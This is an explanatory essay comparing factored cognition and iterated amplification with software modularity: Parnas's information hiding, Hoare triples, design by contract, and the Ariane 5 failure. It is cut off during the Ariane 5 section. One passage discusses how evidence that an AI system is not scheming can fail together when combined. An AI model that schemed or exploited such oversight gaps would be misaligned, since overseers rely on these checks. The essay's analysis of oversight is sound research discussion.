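# Software interfaces and hidden coupling as lessons for splitting reasoning tasks

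## Dividing a question among workers who cannot see each other's work

Factored reasoning is a way of answering a hard question by splitting it into subquestions for separate workers, who can be people or AI models. Each worker sees one subquestion, perhaps with a few supporting documents, and none of the other workers' work. The splitter, who divides the question and hands out the parts, usually also combines the answers. In AI safety, the approach is better known as factored cognition, the name that the non-profit research organisation Ought gave to its project on the subject. Software engineers have long divided large programs in a similar way, among people who do not read each other's code, and have learned a good deal about which divisions work well.

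### From a root question to an answer

The procedure starts from a root question, the one somebody wants answered. The splitter writes subquestions whose answers would help and sends each to a different worker. Each worker answers their subquestion or, if it is still too large, splits it again, so the questions form a tree. Workers pass only their answers up the tree until they reach the root, not their notes, doubts or discarded attempts.

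*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) works through the question of which of two designs for a public transit system is better. The splitter first asks for a comparison of usefulness, a comparison of total cost, and a search for risks in each design. Usefulness is still a large question, so it is divided again into a forecast of how many people will travel, an estimate of delays and breakdowns, and an assessment of which groups each design serves badly. The forecast is divided once more, and one worker measures current transit use, corrects for measurement errors and extrapolates the trend. That worker doesn't need to know anything about construction costs. Somebody at the top still has to make value judgments that no subanswer settles, about how much risk is acceptable and how to weigh a benefit now against a cost in twenty years.

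Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses a thought experiment to explore why workers' context might be kept small. A person with a computer has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes by its own clock, but works so fast that the person sees its answer at once. The person could do far more this way than alone. If every copy also has 100 assistants, the tree holds more than ten thousand workers, each of whom works for at most 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know which problems such a tree could solve and which it could not solve at any size. A question in an unfamiliar branch of physics is a hard case because a person would normally spend months learning the subject before attempting it, but each worker here has only 15 minutes.

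### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, described the limiting case in January 2016, in a short post that he republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A man called Hugh has a question-answering machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". When one reader asked how this ever ends, another, Vaniver, replied that it ends if Hugh splits a question only when he cannot answer it himself. Faced with a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might see that three lemmas would settle it and ask for a proof of each; the copy working on the first lemma might ask for proofs of three smaller ones. Vaniver also noticed that because messages run only up and down the tree, mostly when a worker starts and when it finishes, workers in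 separate branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times without knowing it.

A commenter proposed a tree with ten levels, and ten queries and one day of thinking per person. In reply, paulfchristiano guessed that it could get from no calculus to general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter was also less optimistic, pointing out that a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus.

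Iterated amplification, a training method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, uses the tree of subquestions to train an AI system. A human takes a question *Q* and writes a subquestion *Q*₁, and the current system returns an answer *A*₁. After *k* subquestions, the human writes a final answer *A*. The system then trains on the pair (*Q*, *A*), learning to produce in one step what the human and several copies of the system produced together. The improved system serves as the assistant in the next round, where the questions can be a little harder. The human does not have to split the work efficiently, as long as the team does somewhat better than one copy alone.

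Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 nodes, with a hand-written algorithm in the human's place. The system learned almost as well as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. The experiments provide evidence about training but, as the authors point out, no information about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. In one of the toy problems, the system must apply a fixed reshuffling of 64 items to some item 2*k* times. The algorithm splits this into applying it *k* times and then *k* more times to the result. The worker on either half needs only a starting item and a number, and returns one item. Each subquestion therefore contains everything relevant,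 which is harder to achieve with questions about transit systems.

Language models later took over the workers' role. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), a model writes a list of subquestions and answers each in a separate context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestions. If the wording of the original question suggests a particular answer, this isolation should keep the suggestion from reaching the workers. By October 2026, researchers were building agents that routinely split tasks recursively. *TaReD* (2026) describes one such system, which records which subtasks depend on which others and where each gets its inputs.

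### Why people who supervise AI want small steps

Dividing a task is attractive for AI safety because a person may be able to check each small step when the whole is too large to check. Christiano and colleagues call tasks like setting economic policy or securing a large computer network "beyond human scale" because no single person can do them or judge whether an AI system's attempt is good. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) considers an AI system that summarises thousands of citizens' opinions, and proposes splitting the task until a human could reliably oversee each piece.

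In its 2022 tutorial, also called *Factored Cognition*, Ought drew a related distinction between two ways to supervise a machine learning system. Developers can supervise outcomes by rewarding final results, or supervise the process by inspecting steps that people understand. Factored reasoning supplies the steps that process supervision requires.

It is unsettled whether the steps are easier to judge. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. Humans would check the easier subtasks, and their judgments would pass up the tree to the main question. But some subtasks still require judgments on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting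 still helps as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they leave open how often that holds in safety research. According to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), splitting can also introduce errors when subtasks are vague or lose their context.

Subtasks are sometimes harder to check than the whole task. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains agents on tasks whose final result can typically be checked, for example by running a finished program against tests. The subtasks an agent creates rarely have any such check. Rewarding an agent for solving its subtasks also gives it no information about whether they were the right ones to create. The assumption that small steps are easy to check therefore depends on the task and how it is divided, and a poor division can make it false.

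### Modules and interfaces

A large program is too much for one person to write or to hold in mind, so engineers divide it into modules, parts that they assign to one person or team each as a separate responsibility. Take a program that pays a company's staff. One module records the hours people work, another calculates their pay and a third prints the payslips. The programmer who writes the pay calculation does not read the code that records hours. She relies on its interface, which is everything about that module that the people working on other modules are told and may rely on. Here the interface might be a single sentence: supply an employee's number and a date, and get back the hours that employee worked. Whether the hours come from a clock at the door or from paper forms is hidden behind that sentence, and the company can replace one with the other without touching the pay calculation.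 (Where to put the boundaries is a subject in itself; David Parnas's famous advice from 1972 was to enclose each decision likely to change within one module.)

Integration is the work of joining the modules and running them as one program. Before that, each team makes a local check by testing its own module against its own interface, without looking inside the others. An integration failure occurs when each part passes its own checks but the combination is wrong. Suppose that the first team reports a working day as 7.30, meaning seven hours and thirty minutes, and the pay team reads 7.30 as a decimal, which is seven hours and eighteen minutes. Both modules pass their tests because the interface specifies only "hours", but the employee loses twelve minutes' pay for every such day.

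### The correspondence

These software terms carry over to factored reasoning almost one for one.

| In a program | In factored reasoning |
|---|---|
| The whole program | The root question |
| Module | Subquestion |
| Programmer or team that builds a module | Worker who answers a subquestion |
| Designer who divides the program | Splitter |
| Interface | What a subquestion's answer promises, and what the other workers may rely on |
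| Test of one module | Local check of one answer against its own subquestion |
| Integration | Combining the answers |
| Integration failure | Acceptable answers that combine into a wrong conclusion |

In practice, the two sides differ most in the interface row. Programmers usually write down at least part of an interface, but a splitter often writes only the subquestion. For example, "How many people will use the line?" calls for a number without specifying the year, fare or timetable on which the number depends.

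The comparison with software also assumes that there is already a good way to divide the problem. *The Plan*, a 2023 essay on alignment research, recounts a conversation about this. One participant suggests that large groups can do big things only by dividing the problem along narrow interfaces, so that teams interact through a few limited channels, such as budgeting building space. The other replies that this sounds great if you already have a nice way of dividing the problem. Software engineers get their divisions wrong too, but they have more experience to draw on, because they have built many programs of the same kind, such as payroll programs, while few people have split the same research question twice.

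### Right answers, wrong combination

In the example of the two transit designs, the worker who forecasts ridership might assume a train every five minutes while the worker who estimates maintenance assumes one every ten. Both assumptions are reasonable, and a careful reviewer who checks each answer separately could find no error in either. But the splitter then compares the ridership of the frequent service with the maintenance costs of the infrequent one, and recommends a system whose costs nobody has estimated.

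Ought saw something similar when it tried factored reasoning on people. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and make true and false claims about them. For each claim, an expert built a small tree of subclaims and supporting quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the tree, without the review or the other steps, and a claim passed only if every step passed. Of the 49 trees Ought analysed, 25 had a false root claim, and nine of these passed. That number depends heavily on how one pools the judges' ratings. Another pooling setting, which Ought chose after seeing the data, passed only one false claim but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

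One of the false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", and a judge who has only those words may sensibly find the claim likely. The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, as the rest of the review makes fairly plain; one of them is a college graduate. Ought writes the pattern in terms of probability. If *S* is the claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text, then

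P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

The claim is probable given the quotation alone, but very improbable given the whole review. The second expert had read the whole review and knew the claim was wrong, but could answer only in short quotations, and the evidence was scattered across the text. In most of the nine failures, Ought also blames judges who failed to notice missing evidence, or steps that were too complicated, and those are ordinary mistakes within a step.

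Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem on a larger scale, which they call "aggregation-level failures". They give the example of ten research papers, each with some evidence that a new AI system is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing a goal of its own. The ten papers are very reassuring if read as independent evidence, but if they all rest on one theory of how such systems behave, they can all fail together. Suppose each paper has a one in ten chance of misleading its readers. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If the whole chance comes from the shared theory, the probability is one in ten. Someone who combines the papers as independent evidence can therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of a billion, even if every paper is correct up to its stated uncertainty. AI agents that write code in parallel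 also run into integration failures.

A splitter can sometimes anticipate a dependency and give it its own subquestion. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), for example, divides the problem of defending a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. In the transit example, by contrast, nobody had thought to ask about the timetable. The central question is whether writing down each subquestion's interface in advance exposes dependencies that would otherwise appear only when someone combines the answers.

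## Information hiding: choosing boundaries by what each part keeps secret

How much an interface must contain depends on where the splitter draws the boundary. David Parnas, then a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, showed this by dividing one small program into modules in two ways. Programmers already agreed that a large program should consist of modules with well-defined inputs and outputs, but they had little guidance on what should count as a module. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) gave them the criterion of information hiding, under which each design decision that is likely to change is known only to the programmers of one module.

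### One program, divided twice

The program produces a keyword-in-context index, in which a reader can look up a title by any of its words. It takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and makes every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. *War and Peace* also yields "and Peace War" and "Peace War and", so someone who remembers only "Peace" can find the book under P. The program then prints the shifts of all the lines in alphabetical order. A good programmer could write it in a week or two, but Parnas treated it as a large project because a really large program would have been impractical to work through.

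He thought most programmers would start from a flowchart and make each processing step a module. In this design, an input module reads the lines into memory, packs four characters into each machine word (the unit of memory the computer handles at once), and records where each line starts. A circular-shift module then builds a table of pairs, each with the number of the original line and the memory address where the shift begins, instead of copying out the shifts. An alphabetizing module puts the pairs in alphabetical order, an output module prints the index from the sorted table and the stored characters, and a master control module runs the other four in sequence. The tables are the interfaces, so everyone writing these modules has to know how the tables and the packed characters are laid out.

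The information-hiding design has a module for storing lines, and only its authors know how it stores them. Everyone else gets at the text by calling functions. CHAR(*r*, *w*, *c*) returns the *c*th character of the *w*th word of line *r*, and WORDS(*r*) returns the number of words in that line. A circular shifter offers matching functions, so that other programmers can treat the shifts as if they were a longer list of stored lines. The shifter might keep a copy of every shift, a table of addresses or nothing at all. If a line has *n* words, numbered from 0, then word *k* of the shift that starts at word *s* is word

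(*k* + *s*) mod *n*

of the original line, where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The shifter can therefore work out any character when another module requests it. An alphabetizer has a function ALPH, which makes any preparations, and a function ITH(*i*), which returns the number of the shift in the *i*th place alphabetically. Input, output and master control modules complete the design.

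Parnas pointed out that the two designs could conceivably produce identical running programs. The designs would still differ in what each programmer has to know to write or change a part.

### Five likely changes

To compare the designs, Parnas listed five decisions that somebody might well want to reverse, and worked out which modules each reversal would affect.

| Decision that changes | Flowchart design | Information-hiding design |
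|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a machine word | Every module | Line storage |
| Indexing the shifts instead of storing them | Circular shift, alphabetizing, output | Circular shifter |
| Sorting everything once, before printing | Alphabetizing, output | Alphabetizer |

In the flowchart design, a new input format is the only change that stays within one module. The modules also depend on when sorting happens, though this is less obvious than their dependence on storage. The output module works only if the sorted table is complete before printing starts, so sorting entries during printing would require rewriting both the sorting and output modules. In the other design, ITH returns the right shift whether the alphabetizer has already sorted the whole list or is still finding the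 next entry.

The information-hiding design also lets people start work sooner. They only have to agree on the names of the functions and what goes in and out of them, whereas the flowchart design requires all the groups to work out the tables together. The information-hiding design can run more slowly, because printing a line means calling a function for every character. To reduce this overhead, Parnas suggested a tool that would insert each function's code where programmers call it.

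Parnas chose the program, the designs and the list of changes, so the table illustrates his criterion more than it tests it. *The Secret History of Information Hiding* (Parnas, 2002) describes a project from a software engineering course that came closer to a test. Parnas divided the project into five modules and gave each to a group of students, typically four, who each had to write the group's module by a different method. Any version had to work with any version of the other modules, which made 4⁵ = 1,024 possible programs. Parnas tested 25 randomly chosen combinations, and they eventually ran. The students didn't know which versions he would combine, so they could rely only on the written interfaces. At first he credited his notation for writing interfaces, but he later decided that the notation would not have worked with conventional modules and that the project succeeded because of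 how he had divided it. He reports no comparison with students who divided the same project by a flowchart. Such a comparison would have been better evidence for his conclusion.

### Connections as assumptions

Parnas had seen careless sharing cause problems while on leave at Philips, the Dutch electronics company, in 1969. Over lunch Jan, who was writing a compiler, asked Johan, the database expert, what it means to open a file, because the compiler had to generate the code for it. Johan drew on a napkin the layout of a control block, the record that this code would have to read and alter. Jan's colleagues filed the napkin in a binder and made copies. Months later the layout changed, nobody updated the napkin, and the two products did not work properly together. Parnas had objected at lunch, but Jan needed some information to write his compiler, and Parnas couldn't tell him what to use instead.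 He found the answer in the course. Jan needed an abstract interface for opening files, one that every version of the module could satisfy whatever its layout.

Parnas had drawn a more general lesson in a 1971 paper, which Adrian Colyer's *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016) summarises and quotes. He argued that the connections between modules are the assumptions that each module's programmers make about the other modules, and that a programmer can safely change a module only in ways that leave those assumptions true. Programmers usually described the connections as the calls and data that pass between modules, which Parnas called "a highly dangerous oversimplification". By his definition, the napkin connected the compiler to the database even though it added no call and passed no data.

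Parnas thought that even good programmers create such connections, because a good programmer "makes use of the available information given him or her," including facts such as the order in which another module happens to sort a list. He therefore wanted designers to control who receives which information, instead of relying on programmers to ignore what they know. In 2016, Colyer wondered whether Parnas would still keep source code from other teams. Parnas replied in the comments that he would, and that he would give them documentation of the interface instead. He also complained that programmers had accepted withholding code but wouldn't spend the time to write the documentation that should replace it.

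Factored reasoning automatically withholds information from workers, but it doesn't supply the missing documentation. A worker who lacks a fact will usually have to assume something in its place.

### An interface with too much in it

Parnas also found a fault in his own circular shifter. Other programmers needed to know only that every shift was in the list, that none appeared twice, and which line each came from. He had told them the order as well. Parnas (1971), in an earlier report also called *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, specifies that order exactly. If line *k* has *n*ₖ words, then shift number *l* comes from the first line *h* for which

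*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₕ ≥ *l*,

and the number of words moved to the end is *l* − 1 minus the total number of words in the earlier lines. If *War and Peace* comes first and *Wuthering Heights* second, shift 4 is *Wuthering Heights* with no words moved.

Nobody needed the specified order of the shifts, and it excluded a good design. A shifter could produce the shifts in alphabetical order, so that ALPH would have nothing to do and ITH(*i*) would equal *i*. Parnas classed specifying the order as a design error. A clear and correct specification can therefore still fail because it contains too much.

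Thirty years later Parnas described a second flaw in the example, which he said had been noticed only once. All the modules depended on the data being strings of characters grouped into lines, so the program had to compare words letter by letter whenever it sorted. It would be much faster to sort the words once, number them alphabetically and then compare the numbers, but with those interfaces nobody could make that change inside a single module. Parnas had missed this shared assumption in a program of only six modules, which he had designed to show how to hide such assumptions. He also admitted that he had sometimes judged facts likely to change and later learned of fundamental reasons why they would not. His experience gives some reason to doubt how far anyone can know the right boundaries in advance.

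### Dividing a question by its uncertain choices

Parnas found the flowchart habit hard to break, and students he had warned against it might draw a flowchart an hour later. The equivalent in factored reasoning is to split a question in the order one would think about it. For the two transit designs, that might mean forecasting ridership, then drawing up a timetable, then costing the timetable, then weighing costs against benefits. The later workers then depend on how the earlier ones did their work, even though the split looks tidy. The worker who draws up the timetable, for instance, must know whether the forecast counts journeys or people and whether it allows for a new housing estate.

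To apply Parnas's criterion, the splitter would instead begin by listing choices that are uncertain or open to dispute, such as which population forecast to trust and how to convert future costs into today's money, and would give each choice to one worker. If a new census discredited the population forecast, the splitter would replace it and rerun the same calculations with the new figures, without asking anyone else to reconsider their method. Parnas later wrote a version of the rule with Paul Clements and David Weiss, which *Parnas Modular Structure* reproduces. Under that version, details belong in separate modules if they are likely to change *independently*. By the same reasoning, the opening year of a line and the population forecast for that year should probably go to the same worker, since changing the first means changing the second.

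Some choices in a question are harder to hide than those in the index program. Packing characters differently doesn't alter what CHAR returns, so other programmers never need to hear about it. Running trains half as often does alter how many people ride them. One solution is for the workers to leave the frequency open and answer for each value the splitter might consider. One worker supplies *R*(*f*), the number of journeys a day with *f* trains an hour, and another supplies *C*(*f*), the daily cost. If each journey is worth *v*, the splitter compares

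*vR*(*f*) − *C*(*f*)

for different values of *f*. Suppose that a journey is worth $3. Twelve trains an hour attract 40,000 journeys a day and cost $110,000, while six attract 30,000 and cost $70,000. The frequent service is then worth $10,000 a day after costs, and the infrequent one $20,000. A splitter who unknowingly combined *R*(12) with *C*(6) would get $50,000, for a service that nobody can run.

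Answering for several frequencies takes more work, and it helps only if somebody recognises that the frequency is a choice. A splitter can also repeat Parnas's mistake of specifying too much. If the subquestion calls for ridership "extrapolated from the last ten years", a worker who knows that a large employer is about to move into the area cannot properly use that knowledge.

### Hiding complexity and its critics

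Writing on factored cognition also compares splitting a question to splitting a program. On this view, a split is better the more complexity it hides, so a good subquestion has a short answer that includes everything about it that matters to the root question. Someone who thinks about a chess position for an hour forms many impressions that are hard to summarise, but if the subquestion is whether to move the bishop to e5, the whole answer may be that the move is terrible. Similarly, if a program of 900,000 lines divides cleanly into three, each team's job is only slightly harder than writing a separate program of 300,000 lines, because the team needs to know two short interfaces rather than everything the other teams write.

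One objection is that useful ways of splitting depend on the problem, and that the software analogy ignores what workers lose when they are separated. Suppose a pizza chain wants an ordering app for iPhones and another for Android phones. If the Android team can't see the iPhone team's work, its job is harder because it can't copy the design. The reply is that the analogy is indeed imperfect, but that a larger difference is that software exists outside anyone's head. Once engineers know exactly what a component will take in and return, somebody still has to write the code, but knowing exactly what a worker will return for a subquestion means already knowing the answer. A programmer can therefore finish the pay calculation before the module that records hours exists, while a splitter who knows only that a ridership figure is coming can't finish comparing the transit designs. Engineers can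 also run the finished code and observe what it does, but a line of reasoning often has no comparable behaviour to observe.

Message length is an imperfect measure too. Take a question whose answer is XOR(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)), where *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) are long strings of zeros and ones, and XOR writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Giving *f*(*a*) to one worker and *f*(*b*) to another is sensible, even though both answers are long, because they are easy to combine. The answers would be half as long if each worker produced half of the final result, but for some functions *f*, each would then have to do nearly all of the work. The total work needed to solve the problem may be a better guide than the length of the messages.

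Short answers can also hide the wrong things. "40,000 journeys a day" is short, but it is a poor interface by Parnas's account of connections because it leaves out the timetable the worker assumed.

Another criticism is that workers often can't tell which of their assumptions will matter. A programmer who believes that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac gets by because exceptions come to mind when they become relevant, for example when the code contains a file path. A worker in factored reasoning is more like someone who presents a report at a meeting and then leaves, and so can't supply an unreported detail if a later remark makes it important. Parnas's students were in a similar position, but they had interfaces that someone had carefully prepared.

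### What a boundary costs

Good boundaries make parts easier to replace, but the boundaries become harder to move. The business scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark argue this in *Design Rules*, which the software consultancy Xebia summarises in *design rules the power of modularity*. IBM divided its System/360 family of computers into modules that depended on each other through interfaces. The designers of a disk system, for example, could do more or less as they pleased if they implemented the interface correctly, and competing versions led to better parts. *What You See Is What It Does* (2025), a paper on how to structure programs, describes the economic advantages of modularity as options that designers can exercise as a design evolves. Such options can multiply quickly. In Parnas's class, about 20 pieces of student work could be combined to make 1,024 programs.

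An interface is hard to change once many people have built on it. Barbara van Schewick, a scholar of internet architecture quoted in *Where to draw the line?*, writes that "the inflexibility of the visible information is the price for the flexibility" of what is hidden. A designer who draws a boundary in the wrong place therefore makes the wrong part of the system hard to change. *Where to draw the line?* argues that this is why many new products start as a single piece and are divided into modules later, when people understand them better. For example, the iPhone came before the more modular Android phones.

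Parnas's 1971 paper contains a similar warning about timing. As Colyer recounts, Parnas thought the earliest decisions are the hardest to change because people working on other parts come to rely on them, so designers should begin with the decisions least likely to change. But managers are pushed to divide a project early, before they understand it well, because extra programmers speed it up only after it has been divided.

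A splitter with many workers waiting is under the same pressure. Suppose the splitter sends out fifty subquestions about journeys per weekday and then realises that crowding at rush hour matters more. Most of the answers will be about the wrong quantity. AI workers can answer fifty new subquestions quickly and cheaply, so this mistake should do less damage than it would in a software company, provided somebody notices before the splitter combines the old answers.

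## Interface contracts: stating what a part assumes and what it delivers

Once a designer has chosen the boundaries, somebody has to write down what the people on each side may rely on. Programmers usually start with a signature, which gives a function's name and the types of the values it takes and returns. A contract also states what a part may assume and what it must deliver if those assumptions hold.

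One programmer writes a function DIVIDE(*x*, *y*), whose signature specifies two whole numbers as input and two as output, a quotient and a remainder. Another programmer uses it in a calendar that numbers the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. To find the day that falls *x* days after a Monday, she divides *x* by 7 and keeps the remainder. Dividing 17 by 7 gives a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 3, so 17 days after a Monday is a Thursday.

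For three days *before* a Monday, she calls DIVIDE(−3, 7). The function may return a quotient of −1 and a remainder of 4, which correctly gives Friday, or a quotient of 0 and a remainder of −3, which matches no day. Both results are arithmetically correct, since −3 = 7 × (−1) + 4 and −3 = 7 × 0 − 3. Python's remainder operator gives 4, while C's gives −3. Both behaviours match the signature, so a type checker will find nothing wrong with the calendar.

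### Hoare triples

Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), gave programmers an exact way to write down behaviour. In the notation that later became standard,

{*P*} *S* {*Q*}

means that if condition *P* is true before program *S* starts, condition *Q* is true when *S* finishes. *P* is the precondition and *Q* the postcondition.

Hoare's worked example happens to be division. His program sets *r* to *x* and *q* to 0. Then, as long as *y* ≤ *r*, it subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. When it divides 17 by 7, *r* goes from 17 to 10 to 3 while *q* goes from 0 to 1 to 2. His claim about the program is

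{true} *S* {*r* < *y* and *x* = *r* + *y* × *q*},

where "true" means that there is no precondition. The proof depends on finding a statement that remains true on every pass, which here is *x* = *r* + *y* × *q*. It is true at the start, because *x* = *x* + *y* × 0. Each pass preserves it, because (*r* − *y*) + *y* × (*q* + 1) equals *r* + *y* × *q*. The program stops only when *y* ≤ *r* is false, so *r* < *y* at the end. This covers all the numbers at once, which no amount of testing could do.

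However, if *x* is −3 and *y* is 7, the program stops immediately with *r* = −3 and *q* = 0. The postcondition is true, but the calendar still fails. Hoare had excluded this case by stipulating that all the variables are non-negative, but he put that in the surrounding text, not in the triple. A programmer who copied only the triple would lose an assumption it needs to be useful. To prevent this failure, the programmer could add *x* ≥ 0 to the precondition, or strengthen the postcondition to 0 ≤ *r* < *y* and change the program to satisfy it.

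If *y* is 0, the program subtracts zero for ever. The triple remains true because it covers only what happens if the program finishes. Hoare pointed out this limitation and noted that a program can also fail to finish because a number grows too large for the computer to hold. He thought it was probably better to prove this conditional kind of correctness and rely on the machine to give a warning if it had to stop the program.

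Triples can be joined: if {*P*} *S*₁ {*R*} and {*R*} *S*₂ {*Q*} are both true, then running *S*₁ and then *S*₂ takes *P* to *Q*. The two middle conditions don't have to be identical, as long as what the first program delivers implies what the second needs. Suppose the module that records working hours delivers a number between 0 and 24. It fits with the pay calculation if that needs a number that isn't negative, but not if it needs a whole number. Anyone can discover the mismatch by comparing two lines of text before either team writes any code.

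### Design by contract

In *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992), Bertrand Meyer turned this logic into a working method, which he built into the programming language Eiffel. He compares calling a function to hiring a courier in Paris. The client must supply a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each obligation also protects the other side, so the client can count on the deadline and the courier doesn't have to handle a package that is too heavy or unpaid for.

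In Eiffel, programmers write the precondition after the word "require" and the postcondition after "ensure", next to the code. Meyer calls these conditions assertions, and the computer can check them while the program runs. He adds the invariant, a condition on stored data that must be true before and after every operation. In a family tree, for example, if one person's record lists a child, the child's record must list that person as a parent. An operation may change both records, but it must leave them in agreement.

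A contract also settles who is at fault, whereas with only a signature, the caller's programmer and the function's programmer could each reasonably blame the other. For Meyer, a false precondition is always a bug in the calling program, and a false postcondition is a bug in the function. If DIVIDE has the precondition *x* ≥ 0, the calendar's programmer made the mistake by supplying −3. If DIVIDE has the postcondition 0 ≤ *r* < *y* but no such precondition, DIVIDE's programmer made the mistake.

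Programmers at the time often learned to make every function check everything, in case a caller made a mistake. Meyer objected that each redundant check is more code that can go wrong. He wanted each condition to be the responsibility of either the caller or the function, but not both. This saves work but is safe only if the programmers on both sides have read the contract.

He also had a rule called No Hidden Clauses, which entitles a client who meets the listed conditions to the result and forbids the supplier from adding others. He exempted general rules, such as laws and common business practice, which apply to every contract even when unstated. The exception is hard to avoid because nobody can list everything, but people may disagree about what counts as common practice. Hoare's readers, for instance, had to remember that his numbers were never negative.

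### Replacing one part with another

Hoare noted that a programmer can always replace a piece of a program with another that meets the same specification. The replacement can also exceed it. A new courier who accepts packages of up to 10 kilograms and delivers within three hours can take over all of the old courier's customers. A courier who delivers within one hour but refuses anything over 3 kilograms can't, because some customers may be sending packages of 4 kilograms. If the old contract has precondition *P* and postcondition *Q*, and the new one has *P*′ and *Q*′, the replacement is safe when

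*P* implies *P*′, and *Q*′ implies *Q*.

Lecture slides from the University of Virginia describe this as a weaker precondition and a stronger postcondition. The replacement may demand less and deliver more, but never the reverse. In *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), Liskov and Wing start from the more general requirement that anything a programmer has proved about one type of object in a program should also be true of the type that replaces it.

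This protects customers only as far as they rely on what the contract guarantees. A customer who plans around the old courier always arriving within an hour depends on something the contract doesn't cover.

A similar comparison is necessary when the part stays the same but its surroundings change. If a customer switches from sending documents to sending machine parts, the courier's contract is still valid, but the packages may now weigh 8 kilograms, so somebody has to check that weight against the contract's limit.

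### Parts that depend on each other

Hoare's rule for joining triples applies to programs that run one after the other, and he listed parallel execution among the subjects he had not covered. Modules often run at the same time, however, and each may rely on what the other is doing. A rule known as assume-guarantee reasoning handles the simplest case:

If *A* delivers *G*₁ whenever *G*₂ holds, and *B* delivers *G*₂ unconditionally, then *A* and *B* together deliver *G*₁.

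In the transit example, one worker might conclude that the line will carry 40,000 journeys a day (*G*₁) if 12 trains run every hour (*G*₂). Another worker establishes that 12 trains will run every hour, whatever the ridership. The splitter can then rely on the 40,000 journeys. This works for any number of workers if the splitter can order them so that each relies only on guarantees from earlier workers.

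Suppose the second worker's answer also has a condition: the operator can afford to run 12 trains an hour, and will do so, if the line carries at least 40,000 journeys a day. Both answers can be true even if the line opens with six trains an hour and attracts 30,000 journeys a day, because then neither condition is met. *G*₁ and *G*₂ imply each other, so the two guarantees are either both true or both false, and the answers don't determine which. A splitter who reads only the conclusions may be falsely reassured, because one worker expects 40,000 journeys, the other expects the trains to carry them, and the figures match.

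A further argument can sometimes break the circle, and the usual one is induction over time. Let *G*₁(*t*) mean that the line carries at least 40,000 journeys a day in year *t*, and *G*₂(*t*) that 12 trains an hour run in that year. Suppose that the splitter can establish three facts:

- *G*₂(1) is true, because the city will pay for the frequent service in the first year.
- *G*₂(*t*) implies *G*₁(*t*), because frequent trains attract the passengers in the same year.
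- *G*₁(*t*) implies *G*₂(*t* + 1), because one year's fares pay for the next year's trains.

The city pays for 12 trains an hour in year 1, and those trains bring 40,000 journeys. The fares from each year then pay for the next year's trains. The argument needs both the city's initial money and the delay between collecting fares and spending them. Without the city's money, the workers' answers are compatible with a line that never has frequent trains.

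Induction of this kind works for promises that something will *stay* true, but not in general for promises that something will eventually happen. Suppose two displays both start at 0, and each copies the other's number once a second. Each display stays at 0 as long as the other has been at 0 so far, so both stay at 0 forever. Each would also change to 1 a second after the other did, but neither ever changes, because nothing makes either one change first.

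### Ariane 5 and an inherited limit

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that converted a number from one format to another. The rocket's inertial reference system, which measured its position and movement, had its own computer and ran practically the same software as on Ariane 4. Part of that software calculated horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, as a 64-bit floating-point number. It then converted the result to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.

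On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias could not reach the limit while this calculation ran. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 37 seconds after engine ignition began, the bias was too large to convert.

Engineers had known that conversions like this could fail. They had identified seven variables at risk but protected only four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and had reasoned that these values were either physically limited or well within a safe margin. Several project partners jointly agreed to this. The board found no justification for the decision in the code and no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the three variables.

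Ariane 5 did not need the calculation. It aligned the instruments before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that controllers could restart a countdown after a late hold without repeating the alignment, which would take 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation, but the engineers had kept the feature so that the two rockets' software would be the same.

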